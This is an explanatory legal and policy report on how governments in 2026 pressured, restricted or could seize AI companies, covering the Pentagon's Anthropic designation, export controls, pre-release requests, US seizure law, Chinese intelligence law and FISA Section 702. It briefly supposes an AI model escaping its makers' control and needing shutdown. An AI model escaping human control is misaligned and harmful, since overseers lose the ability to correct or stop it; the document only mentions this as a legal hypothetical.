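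Anthropic said that these words describe people with hostile intent, but Katsas held that they do not require it. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains the reasoning. To "manipulate" can mean to operate or control something skilfully, and to "deny" can mean to decline to allow it. A supplier that controls what its product will do, and so keeps the military from using it in some lawful way, therefore meets the definition however good its motives.

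Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority found that safeguards trained into Claude, as distinct from its usage terms, had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In one such case, which also came up in California, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial Claude rather than the government version. The majority held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term, not because of the company's views on AI regulation, and that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond. Katsas wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks.

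Henderson concluded from the same list of verbs that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who use deception. She pointed out that under the majority's definition, any contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon considers unreasonable poses, for that reason alone, "not only a risk but a certainty of manipulating" the product.

Henderson has the better reading. The best argument for Katsas's approach is that a commander may not care whether a tool fails because of a spy or a licence condition. But a buyer can read a licence condition before signing and go elsewhere. Hidden code gives the buyer no such chance, so a government needs a fast, exceptional power against the people who plant it. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) makes a related criticism, that the majority took key definitions from a dictionary when Congress's own words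 described a different threat.

The two rulings are partly compatible. The older law uses the word "subvert", which is harder to read neutrally than "manipulate". Lin was also judging the president's instruction and Hegseth's ban on commerce, which went much further than removing Claude from military systems. But the courts disagree about why the Pentagon acted and whether it gave Anthropic a fair hearing.

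On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November. On 20 November Morse thought the full court would probably take it, because the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The government had also appealed against Lin's March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

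### Who should set the limits?

The government's case starts from accountability, since voters can't remove a software company's board. The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief on the government's side in Washington, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. But AFPI objects to a company becoming part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Michael gave an example in a court declaration, where he said Anthropic's leaders told officials in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. On the government's view, an officer should not have to phone a supplier when missiles are on their way.

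The Pentagon also argued that if it had only stopped buying Claude, the model would have stayed in military systems through subcontracts, because other contractors build Claude into what they sell. This is the best argument for a designation over a cancellation. Lin gave it little weight because Michael's memo had not mentioned it and because ordinary procurement rules already offer ways to deal with risky subcontractors.

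Anthropic argues that it never tried to hold the military to its terms, since it had offered to leave. Lin's ruling expressly leaves the government free to choose another supplier. The company objects to being punished for stating a limit, beyond losing the contract. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the argument in its rehearing petition that the D.C. Circuit's ruling leaves American companies at risk of punishment when they refuse Pentagon demands. A firm that expects this may keep quiet about what its model can't safely do, or avoid military work, and neither would help the military.

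Accountability is a good reason for the Pentagon to refuse Anthropic's terms and to remove Claude from its weapons and networks, including the parts that subcontractors supply. It doesn't justify forbidding an aircraft manufacturer to use Claude for payroll. In court, the government did not defend that ban and conceded that Hegseth had no statutory authority to impose it.

The government's lawyers also undermined the logic of the original threat. They told Lin that the Pentagon feared secret changes to Claude "regardless" of its contractual rights. Lin inferred that signing on 27 February would not have protected Anthropic. If that is right, companies facing the next ultimatum have less reason to give in, because complying may not protect them. But the lawyers may only have been looking for an argument that would hold up, and signing in February might have ended the matter.

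### Export controls

On 12 June, a Commerce Department letter barring foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 led Anthropic to take both offline within hours.

US export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country, even if it happens in the United States. This "deemed export" rule is how an export restriction could apply to Anthropic's own staff and to customers inside the country. Extending the rule to a running model is open to challenge. A customer who queries a hosted model receives an answer but never the weights or the code, so it is not obvious that any technology has been released.

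Anthropic had no time to test this. Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5, and a company can't check the nationality of all of a public model's users in a weekend. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the ban on foreigners "chaotic".

The government allowed the models back in stages. On 26 June, according to the intelligence firm Stratfor, the Commerce Department cleared Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to a small set of government-approved organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models were available again on 1 July. The episode took less than three weeks, far less time than a full lawsuit would have.

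Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* carried critics' view that officials were probably not very frightened by the model and were continuing their feud with Anthropic. It also called the action the worst kind of licensing, because it was arbitrary and came after release. The suspicion of a feud is a guess about motives. The sequence of events makes it understandable, but what then happened to OpenAI counts against it.

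### Requests before release

The June executive order set up a voluntary channel through which the government can see a new model up to 30 days before release. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*. A company relying on that clause would conclude that it could release a model whenever it liked.

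On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. Stratfor quotes OpenAI as saying it did not want this kind of process to "become the long-term default", but thought cooperation was the best route to wider access. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, observed that the industry had been wondering since 12 June whether Anthropic was a special case. OpenAI had no comparable quarrel with the Pentagon, so the GPT-5.6 request suggests that Anthropic was not a special case.

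Two weeks earlier, the government had forced Anthropic's best models off the market, so it did not need to repeat the threat to OpenAI. In terms of the formula, that action had raised q for every other company, and a delayed release was a small loss compared with a forced withdrawal. This explanation of OpenAI's agreement is an inference, since the company may have had other reasons. Just Security, an online forum for legal analysis, notes that companies often join voluntary schemes out of self-interest, and a developer that wants government customers has a strong incentive to cooperate.

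The government has a reasonable case for examining models before release. If a model can find and exploit software flaws, checking it beforehand does less harm than withdrawing it afterwards, when hospitals and banks may already depend on it.

The main objection is to the lack of rules. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that officials finalised the voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. In June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already argued that the order had produced involuntary preapproval. The two think tanks lean left and right respectively, so the complaint isn't partisan. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes a wider pattern of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. Under a licensing law, a company can read the criteria, apply,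 and appeal a refusal, but a company that agrees to an informal request has no decision to appeal. This makes requests legally more secure than the designation or the June letter.

### The threat of a DPA order

Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act in February but then chose the designation, so it was never settled whether he could lawfully have used the Act to change Claude's terms. Anthropic did not give in, and the threat later hurt the government in court. Lin cited it as evidence that officials did not believe the company was a saboteur, because they would not have wanted to force a saboteur to supply the army.

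In November 2026 a press report said officials had discussed using an order under the Act to reinstate the chief executive of Nvidia, the AI chipmaker. The Pentagon denied the report. Such an order would have been a strange use of the Act, which has an exception for employment contracts. But a board that hears officials are considering an order may comply before a court can rule on whether it would be lawful.

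### What each tool achieved

| Tool | What officials wanted | What they got |
|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain designation | Claude for any lawful use | Anthropic kept its two limits; the appeals court upheld its exclusion from military supply |
| Export controls | Two models out of foreign nationals' reach | Both models offline for everyone, the same day |
| Request before release | A restricted start for GPT-5.6 | A restricted start, with OpenAI objecting to it as a lasting practice |
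| Threat of a DPA order | Claude without its usage terms | No change in Anthropic's position |

In both successful cases, the government demanded that a company hold something back. A company can do that alone and immediately, officials can see whether it has, and the loss ends when the restriction does. In February, by contrast, the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to give up a public commitment permanently. Anthropic told the court that dropping the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", so it considered complying very damaging. These few cases, all under one administration, are weak evidence for a general rule. A smaller company that depended on military contracts might well have signed.

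The designation may have worked better on other companies than on Anthropic. Lin concluded that officials had punished Anthropic publicly to make an example of it, presumably for other AI companies and defence contractors. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break, and Elon Musk's xAI had recently signed a contract to bring its model Grok into classified systems. But both companies were already talking to the Pentagon before 27 February, and Hegseth had told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns, so making an example of Anthropic may have had little effect.

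The government still needed Anthropic after the designation. In April, while government lawyers were defending the exclusion, senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos, the company's new model for finding software flaws. According to news reports that Anthropic submitted to the court, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was already deploying the model.

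## Could a government seize an AI company or its models?

In a war, a US president could lawfully take over a factory whose owner had refused a military order. The president's power to take over a data centre is less clear, and no statute plainly lets him take model weights. Congress could change that, or nationalise an AI company, if it were willing to pay the owners.

Seizure means taking control of property, usually temporarily, while the owner keeps the title, whereas nationalisation means taking ownership. The distinction is less clear for model weights, because officials who return a weight file can keep a copy. A seizure of weights may therefore be permanent.

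### Radio stations, a retailer and the steel mills

On 6 April 1917, the day the United States entered the First World War, President Woodrow Wilson ordered the navy to take over the country's radio stations. The navy ran the commercial stations it could use and closed others, including amateur stations. The Radio Act of 1912 clearly authorized a president to do both in wartime, and it promised owners compensation for government use. After the war, the navy secretary, Josephus Daniels, asked Congress to make the navy's control permanent. Congress declined, and the commercial stations went back to their owners in 1920.

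During the Second World War, the US government took over dozens of mines, railways and factories, mostly to end labour disputes. The best-known target was Montgomery Ward, a retailer whose chairman, Sewell Avery, defied an order to extend a union contract. In April 1944 soldiers carried Avery out of his Chicago office. The government soon gave the business back, but took over part of it again in December and stayed until October 1945. A trial judge held that a law about war production did not cover a retailer, but an appeals court disagreed. The Supreme Court never decided the question, because by then the government had given the business back. An AI company could similarly argue that laws Congress wrote for factories do not cover it.

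In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled against President Harry Truman's seizure of most of the country's steel mills. The steelworkers' union had called a strike for 9 April, during the Korean War, and Truman believed that a stoppage would endanger the troops. A few hours before the strike was due, he ordered the commerce secretary to take possession of the mills. The secretary told the companies' presidents to keep running them as operating managers for the government. The companies obeyed under protest and sued, and they won in the Supreme Court on 2 June, 55 days after Truman's order.

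In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no authority to seize steel mills. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that a president's power to seize property must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. Two statutes did allow seizures, but the government admitted that it had not met their conditions. It called the procedure in one of them, the Defense Production Act, "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming for the crisis which was at hand", an objection that officials might be tempted to raise again in an AI emergency.

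Black also rejected Truman's reliance on his power as commander in chief. He accepted that "theater of war" might be an expanding concept, but not that a president could therefore take private property to keep labour disputes from stopping production. A government that justified seizing a data centre by calling it part of the battlefield in a cyberwar would have to overcome that reasoning.

### An order to seize a data centre

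Later courts have relied less on Black's opinion than on a concurrence from the same case. Justice Robert Jackson, in *Youngstown Jackson Concurrence*, sorted presidential actions by what Congress had done about the subject:

- Congress has authorised the action, expressly or by implication. The president's power is then at its greatest.
- Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The result is likely to depend on "the imperatives of events" more than on legal theory.
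- The president is acting against what Congress wants. His power is then "at its lowest ebb", and he can win only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's reach.

Suppose officials want a company's model to defend the power grid, the company refuses, and the president sends troops to its data centre. If he has followed a seizure statute, the company can argue only that the statute doesn't cover data centres or that he missed a step. If he has bypassed the statutes, the company will argue that he is defying Congress, which set conditions for seizing plants and let the Defense Production Act's requisition power lapse in 1953. The government would answer that letting a temporary power expire is different from voting one down, as Congress did in 1947, before Truman seized the steel mills. The company has the better argument, because Congress has provided ways to get supplies from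 an unwilling firm, and a president who ignores them is in much the same position as Truman.

No seizure statute covers a case where a model has escaped its makers' control and officials need the building for six hours to switch off the machines. A judge would probably give the president more room to act, because Congress has been silent, the seizure is short and the danger is immediate. That could change if Congress passed a shutdown law with its own procedure, since the power of a president who bypassed it would again be at its weakest.

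Congress may also weaken the president's position if it considers a seizure power for AI and rejects it. Lawyers for an AI company would cite that vote, as the steel companies' lawyers cited the 1947 vote. According to the Cairo Review, a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn already refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence.

### Laws that allow seizure after a refusal

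One of the two statutes that Truman did not use is still in force. It is part of the Selective Service Act and now appears in the U.S. Code under *Utilization of industry*. It requires no war or declared emergency. The president must find that national security calls for prompt delivery of "articles or materials" that Congress has authorised the government to buy exclusively for the armed forces, or for the now-defunct Atomic Energy Commission. He can then place an order with anyone whose plant, mine or other facility can produce them or could readily convert to doing so. If the company refuses, delivers late or won't supply at the price the law provides for, he may take immediate possession of the facility and run it.

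An AI company contesting an order would first point to the words "articles or materials". Unlike the DPA's allocation clause, this law does not mention services, and access to a hosted model looks like a service. The government could instead order a copy of the model and argue that the copy is an article. It would still have to show that Congress had authorised buying that article exclusively for the armed forces, which would be difficult for a model that millions of civilians use.

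Another obstacle is that the president must notify the armed services committees of any order above $25 million and then wait 60 days, not counting long recesses. During the wait, either house may pass a resolution of disapproval. The Supreme Court held in 1983 that one house cannot veto executive action by itself, but the notice and waiting requirements may survive that ruling. At $3 per chip-hour, $25 million pays for 20,000 chips for 17 days, so the 90-day order in the earlier chip example would be far above the threshold. The cyberattack might be over before the waiting period ended.

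The *Industrial mobilization* provision in Title 10, the part of the U.S. Code on the armed forces, has no spending threshold and requires no notice to Congress, but the president can use it only "in time of war or when war is imminent". He may then order "necessary products or materials" from a company that makes or could make them. If the company refuses, he may take a plant that is equipped to manufacture arms, ammunition or "necessary supplies for the armed forces", or that could readily be converted to do so. A targeting model could well count as a necessary supply. A data centre does not easily fit the description of a manufacturing plant, though one that trains models fits better than one that only runs them.

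The Communications Act of 1934 continues the power Wilson used in 1917, and a president can use it without a company first refusing an order. The Act, as codified in the U.S. Code, lets a president who has proclaimed a state or threat of war close wire communication facilities or put them under the control of a government department. For radio stations, a proclaimed national emergency is enough. A data centre is probably not a communications facility, but its network connections may be. If they are, the government could cut a model off from the outside world, so the power is much better suited to stopping a model's use than to demanding its services.

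### What would the government owe for model weights?

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. The industrial seizure laws also require compensation and describe payment for a seized plant as rental. Under the Communications Act, an owner who rejects the government's figure receives 75% of it and may sue for the rest of the just compensation.

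Courts usually set compensation at market value, based on the owner's loss rather than the government's gain, so a company would get nothing extra if its weights helped win a war. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, so a company could probably claim compensation for weights it had kept secret. But nobody sells frontier weights on an open market, so a judge would need another way to price them.

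One way to value a model is by its replacement cost. The invented company from the chip example trains a model on 60,000 chips for 120 days. At $3 per chip-hour, that costs $518.4 million, excluding staff, data and failed experiments. The replacement cost also falls fast. If better methods halve the necessary computing power every eight months, a model that performs equally well would cost about $259 million to train eight months later.

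The company's lost profit depends heavily on what the government does. Suppose the company expects the model to earn $200 million a month for eight months, until a successor replaces it. If the government takes the weights and forbids the company to use them, the loss is $1.6 billion. If the government only takes a copy, and the company loses $10 million a month in sales to federal agencies, the loss is $80 million. The company would also argue that each new copy makes a leak more likely, and that a leak could wipe out the value of the secret. A judge would have trouble quantifying that risk before a leak.

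Compensation can cover more than a building's rent. In *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court held that the owner of an Omaha laundry, which the army had used for more than three years, could also claim for lost customers. An AI company would lose customers faster than a laundry if the government took it over.

Because such losses are hard to value, a court may be more willing to block the seizure, which could help the company more than compensation would. In 1952 the government argued that the courts should not stop its seizure of the steel mills, because the steel companies could sue for full compensation afterwards. The U.S. Supreme Court doubted that they could, and thought much of the damage would be "difficult, if not incapable, of measurement". An AI company seeking an injunction could make the same argument, and would have more reason to.

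### The next morning

Immediately after seizing an AI company, officials might have its model weights, any chips it owns, its code, and a large archive of documents and chat messages. With these, they could switch off the existing model, or run it with help from a few people who know the serving software. If the company rents its chips, officials would get a contract with a cloud provider instead, and would have to keep paying the provider or seize it too.

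In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the former frontier-lab engineer jhallard describes the model as an asset that loses value over time. In the essay's hypothetical conflict, the seized model falls behind the best closed models within a quarter, and within a year it risks being worse than what hobbyists run at home. Building the next model takes judgement that the company has never written down as a procedure, since even insiders often can't explain why a training run went well. It also takes customers' data and new money from investors, and both groups may leave after a takeover. By the end of the scenario, the government controls a company that is no longer at the frontier.

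The essay is one engineer's thought experiment, but it cites a real case. Meta hired leading researchers from rival laboratories with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, and as of early 2026 it had not caught up with the best US companies. Those researchers came willingly, so a government that had the experts but not a team that worked well together could expect at least as much trouble.

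Truman's order seizing the steel mills suggests how officials might limit disruption. It kept managers in their jobs, left existing contracts in force and let the companies continue paying dividends. A similar seizure of an AI company could maintain its cloud contracts and payroll from the start, but it could not stop researchers from leaving. Unlike the steelworkers, they can find another employer within days, and they might not cooperate even if they stayed. Seizure is therefore a reasonable tool for stopping an existing model or running it during a short emergency, but a poor one for developing the next model.

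### Soft nationalisation

For these reasons, some AI governance researchers think a takeover is unlikely. They expect "soft nationalisation", in which officials acquire smaller powers one at a time until the government makes the decisions it cares about, though the company remains private.

The argument that officials would nationalise an AI company only as a last resort rests on the difference between owning a company and controlling it. A government worried about cyberweapons wants a say in who uses a model, how the company guards the weights and which employees can see them, but has no use for the company's consumer app. It can get that control through reporting duties, security rules, customer vetting, limits on computing power or clearances for staff, and it can add more measures as the danger grows. Full ownership would cost far more and start a long legal fight. At Google or Meta,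 it would also mean separating an AI laboratory from a much larger business.

The Cairo Review expects the United States to begin with reporting and testing, then set conditions on training and release, and then move to classified work and government claims on capacity, in roughly that order. It compares the likely result to the defence industry, where firms are privately owned but depend on the state. In *What Happens If America Nationalizes AI?*, published in The Atlantic in April 2026, Wong and Shroff reported that officials in Washington were exploring options from regulation to nationalisation. They described board appointments, military contracts and federal staff inside AI companies as soft nationalisation already under way. They also reported the option of treating AI companies as utilities. According to Claw Times's account of the article, the government could then cap prices, require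 reliable service and guarantee every customer basic access.

In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that the US government must treat the security of frontier AI companies as a national security responsibility, and no longer as a private business decision. Adam Thierer opposes both hard and soft nationalisation in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and notes that every major technological revolution has brought calls for central control.

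The events of 2026 mostly fit the prediction. The government used a blacklisting, an export letter and an informal request, and it seized nothing. Even when Anthropic kept its two limits, officials settled for excluding the company. But none of this happened in a large war or after a disaster. The prediction is sound for moderate alarm but much weaker for panic, because the cost and the lawsuits would probably not deter a president and Congress from seizure if they believed a company was about to build something that could decide a war or escape human control.

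### Does a stake give the government control?

Equity stakes seem to fall between regulation and ownership, and the US government has been buying many of them. *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department’s Equity Stakes* (Press, 2026) lists stakes of 15% in the minerals company MP Materials, 10% in Trilogy Metals and 40% in a smelting venture with Korea Zinc. The Pentagon has never stated a legal basis for these purchases, and Press finds the likely legal bases unconvincing. *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) reports that Washington held stakes in 40 companies by November 2026. Klaassen considers them bids for control with no exit plan.

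AI companies may be the next to come under some government ownership. According to Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026), President Trump said in June that he would meet their bosses to discuss a government stake, and OpenAI was later reported to be discussing a gift of 5%. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the major AI companies, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI*, which disapproves of the idea. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) call for full nationalisation of the two companies if investors turn them down. Fortune (2026) reported that Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, told fellow technology executives that their companies were going to be nationalised.

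The control a stake brings depends on its terms. Suppose founders own 20% of a company in shares with ten votes each, and everyone else's shares carry one vote. For every 100 shares there are 280 votes, so a government with 5% of the shares has 1.8% of the votes. In 2025, the U.S. government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, with no board seat and a promise to vote with the board on most matters. The same year, it took a single "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which gives it more control than the Intel stake because the president can veto decisions such as closing certain plants.

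The terms are often not public. In October the president announced that taxpayers would receive 40% of a new shipyard belonging to the defence company Anduril. Herbst (2026), in *The Charter*, found no term sheet and could not tell whether the stake came with any say in how the business is run.

A former official's seat on a company's board does not by itself give the government control of the company. OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, to its board in 2024. A director with that background may understand what officials want, but owes legal duties to the company and does not take orders from a former employer. The government would have more influence over a director it could appoint and remove.

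A public stake can also give the company leverage over the government. Tech Policy Press suggests that AI companies may welcome a public share of 1, 2 or 5 percent as political insurance, because the government would then profit from the company's model sales and lose money whenever it ordered a model off the market.

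## What do intelligence and security laws require of companies and citizens?

Intelligence laws make companies and citizens help the state gather information, usually in secret. China's law applies to every organisation and citizen. American, British and Australian laws apply mainly to companies that carry or store communications, though some also bind individual employees. Legislators did not write these laws with model weights in mind, so lawyers have to infer an AI company's obligations from general wording.

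### China's National Intelligence Law

China's legislature passed the National Intelligence Law in June 2017. In one English translation of the *PRC National Intelligence Law* (2017), Article 7 requires any organisation or citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with the state intelligence work in accordance with the law". They must also keep secret what they learn about that work.

Article 14 gives the agencies a matching power to ask organisations and citizens for necessary support, assistance and cooperation in lawful intelligence work. An officer who wanted an AI company's chat logs would cite Article 14 when asking for them, and Article 7 if the company hesitated. Article 8 is meant to restrain the agencies by requiring intelligence work to follow the law, respect human rights and protect the lawful interests of individuals and organisations. But the law gives a company no way to argue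 in court that a request breaks Article 8. The company can only complain to more senior officials. Anyone who obstructs intelligence work risks up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution in a serious case.

Many Western officials and analysts read Article 7 as a general duty to help with any intelligence request. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, called the new obligations "ill-defined and open-ended" and saw a shift from defence to offence. The law could make citizens help with spying, while earlier Chinese laws mostly required them to help with counterespionage. NCSC (2023), the US government's counterintelligence centre, warned that Chinese laws may compel Chinese nationals working for American firms in China to assist. A Chinese engineer in a foreign AI company's Beijing office could then receive a request without the employer knowing.

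Jeremy Daum, a Yale legal scholar who runs the website China Law Translate, reads the duties more narrowly. Chinese statutes often open with broad statements of what everyone should do, and an agency normally needs a more specific provision before it can demand anything. The text partly supports this reading. Article 11 describes the agencies' work as collecting intelligence on foreign-linked acts that endanger China's security and interests, Article 14 covers only "necessary" help, and the law penalizes obstruction, which may not include declining to help. Gu Bin, a law scholar in Beijing, defended the law in the Financial Times. The Diplomat's *The Real Danger of China's National Intelligence Law* (2019) replied that asking ordinary Chinese citizens to defend the country against unspecified threats has a bloody history.

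The narrower reading fits the law's wording better, but it would not help a company much. Daum titled his 2024 essay *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, and Why it Doesn't Matter*. Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, had made a similar point in 2019 about a legal opinion that the telecoms company Huawei used to reassure US regulators. Huawei's lawyers explained what the statutes require, but Clarke answered that this matters little if no company can go to an independent court and win against the security agencies. The Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions* describes the law as codifying existing practice, so repealing Article 7 would probably change little.

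### Mobilisation in a war

The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 gives officials much more specific powers, but only after a formal decision. If China's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity or security is threatened, the legislature's standing committee can decide on full or partial mobilisation, and the president then issues the order.

After that, local governments from county level upwards may requisition civilian resources if official reserves cannot meet the need. The law defines these as facilities, equipment, sites and other materials that people use in production, services or daily life. This definition easily covers a data centre but not a file of model weights, although officials who take over a data centre would probably also get the weights stored there. The government returns the property after use, or compensates the owner if it cannot.

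The law also requires men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 to perform defence service, with exemptions for groups such as schoolteachers and pregnant women. This service means supporting military operations, preventing and relieving war damage, and helping to keep order. Supporting operations could plausibly include keeping a military AI model running, but years of research on the next model would be harder to include. The law also lets the state take control of whole industries, including information networks, and restrict where and when people move.

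### Control without an order

Beijing rarely needs these powers in peacetime, because AI companies depend on officials in many other ways. Since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm if the service could influence public opinion. The regulator may delay the next registration of a company that annoys it. Officials don't have to cite the National Intelligence Law to do this, and the company can't appeal because it hasn't been refused.

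The Communist Party also operates inside companies. Its constitution calls for a party organisation wherever three or more members work, and company law requires firms to provide the conditions for its activities. In many private firms, the organisation does little beyond holding study sessions. But its members may include senior managers, so the party can pass on an instruction through someone who already runs part of the business. Small state shareholdings can add to this influence. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1% of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and obtained the right to appoint one of its three directors. This gave it much more influence than the US government got from its 10% stake in Intel.

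Travel controls show how informal instructions reach individual researchers. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Those who went anyway were told to report their plans beforehand and brief officials afterwards. Officials worried that travellers might reveal confidential information, and that Washington might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. In March 2025 The Information reported that the AI company DeepSeek had restricted some employees' foreign travel, and that its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding some employees' passports. When an employer holds passports, the state doesn't need to issue a formal ban, so the employee has no official decision to contest.

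Under Article 33 of the Counterespionage Law, as revised in 2023, the state security authorities can also formally bar a Chinese citizen from leaving the country for a set period if they think the departure might endanger national security or seriously harm national interests. Immigration officials help enforce such restrictions, according to a commentary on the legal website Mondaq.

### How Beijing reversed the sale of Manus

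Manus had tried to get out of Beijing's reach. After an American-led funding round in May 2025, the company closed its Chinese offices and moved to Singapore, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). Meta bought it that December for more than $2 billion. *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) reports that Chinese authorities began investigating almost immediately, and that Meta maintained the deal "complied fully with applicable law".

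Beijing had little direct power over the sale of Manus, a Singapore company, to an American one, but it did have power over the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, Chinese citizens whom it had barred in March from leaving the country. In April regulators ordered the companies to undo the sale. Manus announced on 11 August that it would become independent again. To comply, it also deleted the data that users had generated since 29 December 2025.

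Within days, the Financial Times reported that Beijing planned to lift the travel ban, according to RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026). Citing the same report, *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令*, from the Hong Kong business newspaper 信報財經新聞, added that Xiao had told staff to expect him back in Singapore soon, and that regulators had assured Manus they would leave its operations alone once it had separated from Meta. Caixin's *Manus正式恢復独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026) reported that the founders were running an independent Manus again from 1 September, after its earlier shareholders, including the Chinese technology company Tencent, had bought it back for $2 billion. Their return to running the company does not prove that Xiao and Ji had been able to travel.

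The timing suggests that officials used the ban as leverage over the sale, though they never said so publicly. It worked even though the company's offices, registration and new owner were all outside China. But other Chinese founders may conclude that they should leave earlier and not come back for meetings.

### Section 702 in the United States

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets US agencies compel American companies to help collect the communications of foreigners abroad. Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence submit their procedures to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. If the court approves them, the government can send directives to providers and then name the email addresses or phone numbers it wants, without a separate court order for each person. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*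 (2026) cites an official estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025.

The best-documented refusal came from Yahoo, which declined to obey directives issued under a temporary law that preceded Section 702. Its main reason was that it thought the directives violated its customers' constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. The government went to the surveillance court, which on 25 April 2008 ordered Yahoo to comply. According to a U.S. Department of Justice statement, the court found a foreign intelligence exception to the warrant requirement. The court refused to suspend its order during Yahoo's appeal, so Yahoo began to comply under threat of contempt, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Directives to Yahoo Pursuant to Section 105B*. Yahoo lost the appeal in August.

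Feeney reported in *Yahoo faced steep fines for ignoring government data demands* (2014) that the government had threatened Yahoo with a fine of $250,000 a day. Yahoo's lawyers later explained that the government also proposed to double the fine every week. Yahoo would have owed $26 million after four weeks and $446 million after eight. A fine like that, unlike the $10,000 maximum under the Defense Production Act, would soon matter even to a frontier AI company. The public learned the details only in September 2014, when the government released about 1,500 pages of documents. Until then, Yahoo had been barred for six years from telling its customers that it had fought the government's data demands.

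Challenges can succeed, though. In 2022 a provider whose name is still secret persuaded the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to narrow a directive. The ruling, *In re Petition to Set Aside or Modify Directive* (2022), quotes the directive, which required the company and its officers, employees and agents to "immediately provide the Government with all information, facilities, or assistance necessary" while protecting the secrecy of the collection. The court held that a company may count as a communications provider for one service and not for another, and that the service in dispute fell outside the law. The New York Times later reported that the case concerned a data centre.

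Congress responded in April 2024 by widening the definition. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) explains that a provider now includes any service provider with access to equipment that "is being or may be used to transmit or store" communications, apart from places such as homes, hotels and restaurants. The law also covers the provider's officers, employees, custodians and agents. In testimony to Congress, Goitein (2026) objected that the government could now compel help from "a dizzying range of U.S. companies and organizations". The Justice Department promised in 2024 to use the wider definition only for the kind of provider in the court case, but a later administration could drop that promise. Either way, a company that rents out data centres for AI is now much more likely to be covered.

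Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but existing directives stay in force until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). The court can still enforce them and hold a provider in contempt, and providers keep their protection from lawsuits. The court had reportedly approved another year of collection in March, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027.

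The government wants Congress to restore the law before then. McDaniel reported in *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) that, according to the government, more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702. Sledge reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026) that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to renew it before January, while Senator Ron Wyden and others demanded major reforms such as a warrant requirement. As of 18 November, Congress had not decided whether to include a renewal in the annual defence bill.

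### Britain's secret notice to Apple

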